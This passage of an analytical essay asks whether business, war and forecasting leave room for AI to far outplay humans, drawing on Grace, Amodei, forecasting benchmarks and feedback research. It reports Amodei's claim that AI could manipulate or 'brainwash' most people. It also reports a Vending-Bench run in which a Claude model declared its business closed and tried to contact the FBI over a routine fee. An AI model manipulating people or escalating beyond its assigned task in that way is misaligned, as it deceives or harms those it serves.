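Expert pinball players do something similar. They avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps where they can predict its path. Heninger describes this in his essay *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, but a commenter on the forum version points out that it contradicts his argument that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan to play consistently well. A reviewer on the same page quotes a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly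 because they are tired.

The long comment adds that speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but fast, fairly simple controllers hold it in place. Suppose random events typically push a project off course by one unit a year. After ten years without correction, the typical error is about 3.2 units, the square root of ten. If a manager puts the project back on course every month, the typical error before each correction is only about 0.3 units, and the manager doesn't need to predict any of the events.

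Chaos can help someone who is trying to steer a chaotic system, because a small push may have a large effect. Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* describes a proposal by the researchers Miyoshi and Sun to shift weather systems slightly so that rain falls where it does less damage. AI Impacts notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their actions daily, as new uncertainties grew.

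Steering is a strong reply to the horizon argument wherever a player can observe results and change course, but it may depend more on speed and resources than on intelligence. Human organisations also steer, as when a central bank changes interest rates or a company drops a product that isn't selling. Steering is harder when a rival company or army is trying to stop it. Comments under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* point out that control over a chaotic system lasts only as long as the controller can keep intervening. An opponent who reacts quickly can cancel a small push before its effects grow, or base some decisions on chance so that nobody can predict them.

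Players also can't correct every decision. A company can't easily buy back a business it has sold, and a government can't undo an invasion. Even a far better planner faces the limits on foresight that Barak and Edelman describe when it has to make such a choice, though it might be better at delaying the choice until it knows more.

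## The view that depth varies by domain, and where the sides part

Business, politics and war may each contain both deep and shallow contests, since some decisions are much easier to correct than others. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, looks for the features that make a task deep or shallow. She was examining the argument that superhuman AI would threaten humanity's existence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). That argument depends on there being plenty of room to outperform humans at the tasks that bring power, and she thinks this is still an open question.

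### Which tasks leave room for better play

According to Grace, headroom is low where people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it, as in noughts and crosses or solving a Rubik's cube. It is also low where people already get most of the possible value. She guesses, for example, that forks are 95% as good as they can be. Complex tasks can lack headroom too, because improvement soon becomes intractable, as in weather forecasting.

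Grace expects much more headroom where results depend on beating a rival, because each improvement stays valuable as long as the rival keeps competing. She also expects more in work that is twice as useful when done twice as fast, if thinking takes up most of the time. Crude human methods are another sign of headroom. Before calculators existed, someone could have guessed that machines would beat people at arithmetic, since people can hold only a few digits in their heads. As another example, Grace says she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics. Theory may also show that the best possible performance is far above anything yet seen. She suggests this might be true of chess, but doesn't know.

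Rivalry is a less reliable sign of depth than the others. Noughts and crosses is also a contest between rivals, but it has no headroom. Competition keeps improvement valuable only while improvement is still possible. The use of crude methods can also be a misleading sign, because someone who pictures money as water may still choose roughly the right interest rate.

Grace guesses that there is "a lot" of headroom overall, "but it isn't obvious." She also describes a world with little headroom. Customers would soon learn to resist much better advertisements, and brilliant prosecutors would face brilliant defence lawyers. Companies would go through a few rounds of new attacks and defences, then settle down once everyone knew the tricks. Science would have a brief golden age, but would stay extremely fast only where thinking had been the main cause of delay.

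### Winning more without gaining more

A contest is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Grace points out that a stronger player can beat people at such a contest without getting more from it than human winners did. Suppose two players compete every week for a prize of £100. A program that replaces one of them may win every week instead of every other week, but it can't win more than £100 a week. If the other player buys the same program, each again wins half the time, but both now have the added expense of the program.

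This limits how much a superior competitor can add to the world's wealth or knowledge, but not how much it can take from others. A president may have the same powers whoever holds the office, but a party that loses every election is much worse off than one that loses half of them. A reader commented under Grace's essay that an AI only slightly better at business could outcompete most people almost at once. It would take longer in any contest that involves much luck, because a slight advantage takes many rounds to show.

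Extra ability can also make a player's results worse. *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (Grace, 2026) gives examples from trust and bargaining. People prefer to deal with someone who can't easily break a promise, hide a reaction or change character after five years of kindness. A company might choose a human accountant over a very capable AI because the human couldn't hack its accounts. Grace knows of no such disadvantage for a creature alone in the universe, so the problem comes from needing other people's cooperation. A party leader putting together a coalition needs that cooperation far more than a trader buying shares from strangers does.

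### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, approaches the question as an economist would. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the same way, argues Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), extra intelligence helps little when something else is scarce. He imagines millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and lists what would still hold them back:

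- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and people take time to reply.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much better than people do now.
- Laws, habits and other people's consent rule out many plans.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

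All but the last of these obstacles may weaken with time. Amodei expects intelligence to find more and more ways round them, as when a clever researcher who lacks data designs an instrument to collect it. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong post on his essay, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these obstacles are insurmountable. Amodei already accepts that intelligence will get round some of them, so they disagree mostly about how quickly and to what extent it will do so.

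Amodei is more confident about technology than about economies, where human constraints and complexity weigh more heavily. He doubts that an AI could run an economy from the centre as well as markets do. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson replied that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Amodei also credits human planners with the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies achieved late in the 20th century, and takes this as a sign that intelligence helps people make good economic decisions. The example would be stronger with a count of the planners who tried similar policies and failed.

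His reasons for expecting rapid progress in biology suggest how to look for depth elsewhere. A few researchers make most of the major discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. In business or war, the equivalent signs would be people who win repeatedly and good strategies that went unused for decades.

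Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), puts more weight on strategy. He imagines a "virtual Bismarck" advising a government, and expects powerful AI to make diplomacy and military strategy substantially more effective. He writes that if only one country's military had such a system, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. But his scenario also includes enormous swarms of armed drones, mass surveillance and the ability to break into almost any computer. A country with all of these might win easily even with ordinary strategic advice, so the comparison with mice is weak evidence about how deep strategy is.

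### A price war

Suppose two supermarket chains serve the same towns and each earns £50 million a year. One of them starts a price war and hands its pricing to a planner far better than any manager.

The planner probably gains little by setting the price of one product more exactly, because managers who are roughly right already get most of the value, as with forks. If sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and the rival's price stays the same, a chain whose profit margin per unit is 10% above or below the best one loses only 1% of the possible profit, and a chain that is 30% off loses 9%.

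Speed helps more. The planner could change 20,000 prices minutes after the rival changes its own, while a human team might need days. But a customer who shops on Saturdays won't notice until Saturday, and deliveries by lorry still take the same time.

The most useful thing to know is how long the rival can bear to lose money. Working that out is part of beating an opponent, where Grace expects a lot of headroom, but the answer also depends on private accounts and the patience of a few directors. A good analyst can infer something from published reports and talkative suppliers, but thinking harder about the same reports after that adds very little. A recession or a third chain could upset even the best forecast, and competition law forbids agreeing on prices with the rival.

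The price war also shrinks the profit the chains are fighting over. If it cuts their combined profit from £100 million to £40 million, a chain whose planner wins three quarters of what remains earns £30 million, £20 million less than it earned before the war. Unless victory lets the chain raise prices later, the best move may have been to avoid the war. The planner's speed could be a handicap here, because a chain that can change every price in minutes will find it hard to convince its rival that it will keep prices steady.

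Over five years the planner could do much more, such as moving warehouses or developing its own products. The longer period loosens several of Amodei's limits, but it also makes results harder to foresee, which is Barak and Edelman's main reason for expecting little from long-range strategy. Designing the whole business may be a deep game even if pricing milk is a shallow one, or it may be so unpredictable that a superior planner gains little there either.

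### Five points in dispute

Those who think strategic competition is a deep game expect machines to forecast much better than the best humans, even on elections and wars, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect no meaningful lead over trained people. The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since better forecasters and methods have repeatedly overtaken the previous best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that an AI system now outranks superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on questions taken from prediction sites. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that some of these questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with just a data source and are unlike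 the novel political problems its clients bring. A wide AI lead on political questions would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

The sides disagree about whether anyone can learn strategic skill from scarce feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a program taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. They expect learning about societies to be slow for the same reason, as few people would accept rapid experiments on economic policy. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how little the machines learned from each example. If that is right, a better learner could become a much better strategist from the same history books. But a finance minister may face only one currency crisis in a career, whereas a learner driver gets many corrections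 in an hour. On the shallow view, even an excellent learner can't learn very much from a few such cases, each with many possible causes.

**Whether advantages compound.** A small edge could grow into dominance, or luck and rivals could keep eroding it. Grace separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that if Charlotte has more control over the world than David today, her share will tend to grow. The second is that if Charlotte is merely more intelligent, her share will grow even though David starts with more money and allies. Grace knows of no strong theoretical reason to believe either. The first claim helps David if he starts ahead. Suppose he has £90 million growing at 5% a year, and Charlotte has £10 million growing at 10%. She needs about 47 years to catch up, even if nothing goes wrong.

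**Observed gaps in skill.** After researchers allow for luck and resources, large gaps in performance between firms, leaders and generals should remain if competition is deep, but mostly disappear if it is shallow. Grace leans towards the shallow view for general intelligence, which she thinks brings people only modestly higher incomes and explains little of who holds power. She answers the objection that people are too alike for the comparison to be useful by saying that their abilities often differ widely. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst. She also notes that elephants don't rule gnats, though this is weak evidence because the two hardly compete. A reader replies that studies of intelligence and success may miss the very top of the range, where the largest fortunes could be.

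The sides disagree about how far a player can move or beat opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Amodei expects an AI that knew someone for years to be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people", which would give a skilled campaigner enormous room to improve. Much depends on whether the target has help, since a voter with an equally capable adviser might resist. In war, on the deep view, a much better commander can often overcome a large handicap in troops or equipment. On the shallow view, skill decides wars mainly between sides that are already close in strength, and a large enough army can win under a mediocre general.

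## Whether foresight stops near the best human level

The dispute about forecasting is the easiest of these to test, because events eventually show who was right. By late 2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with some of the best human forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will never outperform these forecasters by much. No forecasting score directly measures how much of the remaining error anyone could remove.

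### Small gaps in score, large gaps in skill

Most studies of forecasting use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

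p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, the lowest average a forecaster can expect. For events with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, someone who says 60% averages 0.22, and someone who has no idea and says 50% averages 0.25. The perfect forecaster therefore beats the uninformed one by only 0.04.

A gap of 0.01 can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a product costs £6.5 million to launch and has a 70% chance of bringing in £10 million. A company that puts the chance at 60% will drop the product, while one that knows the true figure will launch it and gain £0.5 million on average. If the launch cost £3 million, both companies would go ahead, so the better forecast would add no profit.

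Such a gap is also hard to detect. The forecaster who says 60% gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. It takes about 340 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Most contests between humans and machines have used far fewer.

The best achievable Brier score also falls as information improves. Suppose half of the events that look 70% likely actually have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart averages 0.17, below the 0.21 that seemed to be the limit.

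### From experts to superforecasters

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose advice Barak and Edelman cite, spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists did no better in their own field than well-read outsiders.

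Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues found evidence that the ceiling on foresight is higher than it had looked when they entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. They recruited thousands of volunteers, picked out the most accurate 2% each year and called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

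This large, fivefold difference in reach shows that people could foresee more than the experts did, but it does not show how much forecasting could improve beyond the superforecasters' level.

### How predictable social outcomes are

A more direct way to look for the floor is to give good forecasters a great deal of data and see how much they still can't explain. Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues did this in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), where they tried to predict how widely people would share Twitter posts, using extensive data on the content, the users and their past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variation.

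They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could control what the forecaster knew. A forecaster could in theory do much better than their real models, but only with almost perfect information about how appealing each post was. Even slight uncertainty about that substantially lowered the best possible accuracy, and they concluded that realistic limits were not far from the accuracy they had already reached.

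For *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues invited anyone to try to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of work. They gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 families, with thousands of variables recorded from the child's birth to age nine. The researchers scored every team on outcomes they had kept hidden. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables a researcher had chosen.

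With these data, more skill stopped improving predictions almost immediately. The families' lives may be more predictable than that suggests, because a survey can miss a good teacher or a failing employer that a neighbour knows about. Salganik and colleagues also asked for predictions about individuals, whereas a government or a company can often work with averages. For example, it can estimate how many families will face eviction even if it doesn't know which ones.

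### The claim of parity

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, and half are "market" questions from prediction sites. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, scores run from 0 to 100%, and an uninformed guess scores 50%. Forecasters answer different questions at different times, so the scoring adjusts for difficulty.

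In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, made by Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The Institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

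This was sooner than many people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recounts a survey the Institute published that February, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. Many respondents also doubted that beating it would mean much. One pointed out that if enough systems enter, some system will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

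Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects most strongly to how the human forecasts were made. The superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and Good Judgment says they worked largely alone and had little chance to update. Its own experiments suggest that teams do better. The objection is fair, but one feature of the design favours the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* observed that the benchmark compares each AI system with the median of a whole crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That would remove the two-year gap, but the superforecasters might still work largely alone.

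Early rankings can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

### Beating the price on the screen

On the market questions, forecasters see the prediction site's own price from ten days before the deadline, so a model can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

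In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated how much the entrants added to that hint. Someone who just submitted the price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's scale. The Institute's baseline models, which have no search tools, averaged 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Most of the models' apparent foresight therefore came from the people who had set the price.

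Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. About 90 entries might have had no edge in either direction, and chance alone would make roughly two of them appear to beat the market.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument works for the superforecasters, whom the Institute included from the start as the human standard. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Institute had singled out Cassi's system for topping the same leaderboard.

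If the superforecasters' edge over the market is real, the market price was not as accurate as a forecast could be. On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the day their forecasts were due. Across the whole benchmark, ten more days of news improved the market's score by about 0.008. The superforecasters' edge of 0.017 was about twice that, but 57 questions are too few to measure it well.

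The benchmark also leaves little room for a forecaster to show a large advantage. About half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If a price of 3% is correct, the lowest possible expected Brier score is 0.029, which the market already achieves. A much better forecaster would have to show its advantage on the other half of the questions.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times comparison of forecasts of American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters kept its probability at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but one success can't show that their certainty was justified. When an event happens, forecasts of 92% and 100% differ by only 0.006 in Brier score, but when it doesn't, the forecast of 100% is heavily penalised.

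### Professionals against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus updates its comparison of bots with humans through seasonal tournaments. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the bots' questions, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, does the same for the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, and scores the two teams against each other. A score of zero would mean that they did equally well.

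| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Clear lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest gap between the two teams. If they were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

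The bots nearly closed a large gap in less than a year, which suggests that they had been making many avoidable mistakes. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes much of their progress to diligence. An AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and Preseen's agent has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster still thinks the agent's judgment is generally worse than a person's, but he now thinks judgment matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when they lack the time for proper analysis.

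An AI has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* confirms the top two places. Earlier that summer, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

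One victory is weak evidence of who forecasts best, because a cup has only about fifty questions and the world's best human forecasters don't necessarily enter. Of the ten highest-placed humans in the spring cup, only two were in the top ten again partway through the summer. Liang's success on a small budget could mean that extra effort soon stops helping, or that all the competitors depend on much the same language models, or it could be luck.

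### Scott Alexander's test

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes using Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as a test case to settle the argument. If AI forecasters reach the top human level and then plateau, he writes, there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI scores keep rising far beyond it, he argues, we should expect the same in other skills. He expected the first evidence within a year and a decisive answer after two.

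AI forecasters had been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale. Alexander estimated that the best of them stood at about 31, compared with 36 for the top professionals. If that pace continued, they would draw level in about six months and lead by around 11 points a year after that.

A lead of that size would be easy to detect. In the spring tournament, the margin of error on the bots' score was about 3.6 points over 99 questions. Two more years with three tournaments each would add roughly 600 questions, which would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points if variability stayed the same. The test could then distinguish a continuing trend from a halt, but not a halt from a one-point lead. The score changed by only one point between spring and summer 2026, which is far too little to show the direction of the trend.

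A plateau in the scores wouldn't by itself show that they had reached the floor. Humans and machines read the same news and may make the same mistakes, which could keep their scores tied indefinitely at a level well above the floor. Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

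Comparing the best forecaster with an average of several forecasts is a partial check for avoidable error. Averaging can't improve a perfect forecast, so if the average is more accurate, the best forecaster still had room to improve. In the spring tournament, the top bot scored −4.5 against the professionals by itself, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The difference is noisy, but it suggests that even the top bot had avoidable error. If averaging hadn't helped, that wouldn't have shown the top bot's forecasts were as good as possible, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every forecaster makes.

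A continued rise would be stronger evidence, but how strong would depend on which questions produced it. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about events such as elections, while these tournaments also ask about car deliveries and the price of oil. In the spring, the bots trailed the professionals on yes-or-no questions and led on numerical ones, though there were only 21 of those. If AI pulled far ahead only on sales figures, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about politics. A large lead on elections and wars would refute their prediction and show that the best human forecasters' error had been some way above the lowest possible.

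### From forecasts to strategy

A strategist mostly needs conditional forecasts. It's useful to know whether a rival will cut its prices next year, but more useful to know what it will do if we cut ours. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

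A correct conditional forecast can still be poor advice. If supermarkets tend to cut prices when their customers are short of money, a forecaster could rightly predict that a chain that cuts its prices will sell less next year, even if the cuts raise sales above what they would otherwise have been. A planner wants to know the effect of the decision, but in the real world nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The Institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, where researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on.

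The tournaments also test forecasts only over short periods. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them properly over several years. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a contest that AI agents can enter, with questions that may take until the end of 2027 to resolve. This would extend the evidence to about a year, still short of the five or ten years over which Barak and Edelman expect planning to fail.

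AI forecasters could change strategy even if they were no more accurate than people. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes. A company could use AI forecasts for hundreds of small decisions that it now makes by guesswork. Once its rivals bought the same service, it would need better private information or better questions to stay ahead.

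## Learning when feedback is slow and scarce

A forecaster in a tournament finds out within months which predictions were wrong. A chief executive who moves production abroad may wait ten years for the results, and by then the exchange rate, the rivals and perhaps the product will have changed, so people can still argue over whether the move was a good one. Such results are hard to learn from, so even the best strategists may fall far short of the best possible play. But the same shortage of feedback may stop anyone else, human or machine, from getting closer to it.

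### When experience can be trusted

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career finding flaws in people's intuitions, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were very good. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions.

Experts need two conditions to develop reliable intuition. The situation must contain regular patterns, so that what an expert can observe is a reliable guide to what will happen or which action will work. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

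A situation can be regular enough to learn from even when its results are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein put poker and warfare in this group, because the best moves reliably improve a player's chances. They put long-term political forecasts at the other extreme, where nothing an expert can observe is of much use. On this account, war is regular enough to learn from, but most generals get too little practice to do so, while no amount of practice would help someone forecast politics decades ahead.

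It is hard to tell from people's failures which condition is missing. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible because Tetlock's experts did no better than newspaper readers. But experts who seldom get clear feedback would also fail at a task that was hard but possible. In the forecasting tournaments that began two years after Kahneman and Klein's paper, people were scored promptly, and some did far better than the rest. Most of the tournament questions ran for months, so Kahneman and Klein may still be right about forecasts decades ahead.

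### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and *wicked* if it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells his example of a New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. The physician felt each patient's tongue before predicting typhoid, and his predictions always came true because his hands were spreading the disease.

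According to Hogarth and colleagues, a learning environment is wicked when the cases people learn from differ systematically from the cases they later have to judge. A company that hires only applicants with high test scores never learns how the others would have performed. If it also gives its recruits excellent mentors, their success makes the test look better than it is. More cases would reduce random noise, but they may not correct this mismatch, because each new case has the same flaw.

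Much business experience is of this kind. Failed entrepreneurs are less visible than successful ones, so success looks more likely than it is. Managers who abandon a new process after a bad start never find out whether it would have worked. A chief executive can repeat the physician's mistake by giving a favourite division the most money and the best staff, then taking its growth as proof of good judgment.

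### How many results a career provides

The table compares four careers, using round numbers as assumptions to show the scale of the difference.

| Player | Assumed career | Results | Wait for each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player | 50 serious games a year for 30 years | 1,500 games | Hours |
| Online poker professional | 300,000 hands a year for 10 years | 3 million hands | Minutes |
| Chief executive | One major decision a year for 10 years | 10 decisions | Years |
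| General | A few major battles | About 5 battles | Days to months |

Suppose a rule of thumb works 60% of the time and a coin toss works 50% of the time. It takes about 100 independent results for that difference to reach twice its standard error. The chess player could get that many results in two years, but the chief executive would need a century. The poker professional plays enough hands to make up for the larger role of luck in each one.

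These counts leave out some useful experience. Executives see sales figures every month, and generals study other people's battles and take part in exercises. But early signs help only if they predict the final result, and a price cut that raises sales this quarter may ruin a brand within five years. Kahneman and Klein warn that good feedback on short-term tasks can make professionals overconfident about long-term ones.

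### Why the argument cuts both ways

If every chess player could play only five games in a lifetime and learned each result several years later, even the best players would fall far short of the best possible play. They would also seem similar in skill, so an observer might wrongly conclude that chess was a shallow game. If generals are in a similar position, the best of them could fall just as far short.

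But a brilliant newcomer who was also limited to five games would not get far either. Chess programs escape this limit because they have the complete rules of the game. They first overtook people by searching enormous numbers of possible moves, and some later programs learned by playing huge numbers of games against themselves. Nobody has complete rules for a war or a market. So scarce feedback is a reason to expect that better play is possible, but only a player with some other source of practice could achieve it.

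In jobs with noisy results, machines can gain a small advantage over experts without any new source of practice. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Much of their advantage came from consistency, since experts often judge the same case differently on different days. In one experiment, a researcher built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians made diagnoses, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

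This headroom is probably modest. Kahneman and Klein say that none of these studies showed experts missing a strong clue that the rule used, and that the rules were still often wrong. However, most of the rules were simple formulas, so the studies don't show whether a much better learner would find complicated patterns that both the experts and the formulas missed.

### Fifty steps without a dead end

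Barak and Edelman give a mathematical reason to expect machines to struggle with long-range strategy. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a reward. They consider a program that is rewarded only after a long series of steps, any of which may lead to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward, and so of learning anything useful, falls exponentially with the number of steps.

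If each step has a 10% chance of a dead end, the chance of completing 50 steps is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

About 0.5% of attempts succeed, so the program needs 194 attempts on average to succeed once. With 100 steps, it needs nearly 38,000. A computer can quickly play that many games of chess, but a company can't try a ten-year strategy even 194 times.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had another advantage. As Barak and Edelman point out, a chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else. Suppose the 50 steps consist of five stages of ten, and the program can save its position after each stage. It has a 35% chance of completing each stage, so it needs about three tries per stage, or about 14 in all. This works only if the program can check at each save that it hasn't already made a fatal mistake.

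The result also depends heavily on the 10% chance of a dead end at each step. If the chance is 1%, 61% of attempts get through all 50 steps, so a program that already knows how to avoid obvious mistakes would get plenty of feedback from the same task. The calculation is a strong argument against learning strategy from nothing, but it applies much less to a program that starts out competent.

### Three ways to get more practice

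A learner could practise in a simulation, where ten years pass in minutes and it can return to any earlier position. Hogarth and Soyer found that people who watched the results of a simulated random process many times gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. But those simulations followed known rules. If the designers of a simulated supermarket wrongly assume that shoppers forget a price rise within a week, a program will learn to raise prices constantly, and more practice will make it better at exploiting the error.

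Many copies of an AI system could also pool their experience. A thousand copies running a thousand shops would see more in a year than any shopkeeper sees in a lifetime. They would still have to wait ten years for the result of a ten-year plan, and one recession could hit all the shops at once. If the results of any two shops have a correlation of ρ, then n shops provide only as much information about the average result as

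n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent shops. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand shops are worth about ten. Pooling therefore works best for decisions whose results are mostly local, such as where to put the milk. It works much less well for a bet on the whole economy.

The last possibility is to carry over skills from tasks with fast feedback. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while an AI system may train on a trillion, equivalent to 500,000 years of a worker's reading. They argue from this that an AI system will learn most of its abilities in training and little on the job. But the system could also start work having read about more companies and wars than any person could. The written record is a wicked environment to learn from, though, because people write more about winners and often disagree about why they won.

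Skills also carry over between tasks less well than people expect. Kahneman and Klein give the example of financial analysts, who may be good at judging whether a company's products will sell but not whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, an AI system that writes excellent software could be poor at guessing how long a rival will keep losing money. We can find out only by testing AI systems on tasks that resemble running a business.

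### AI systems in charge of a business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The models had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay $2 a day to operate the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a person who had five hours and no earlier experience of the task. Only one person took part, so this is weak evidence that the model was better, and Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

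Most of the failures had little to do with strategy. In one run, Claude tried to stock the machine with goods that hadn't arrived, announced that the business was closing, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the daily fee. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when a model's working memory filled up. We can't learn how well the game could be played from a player that can't keep going for a few months.

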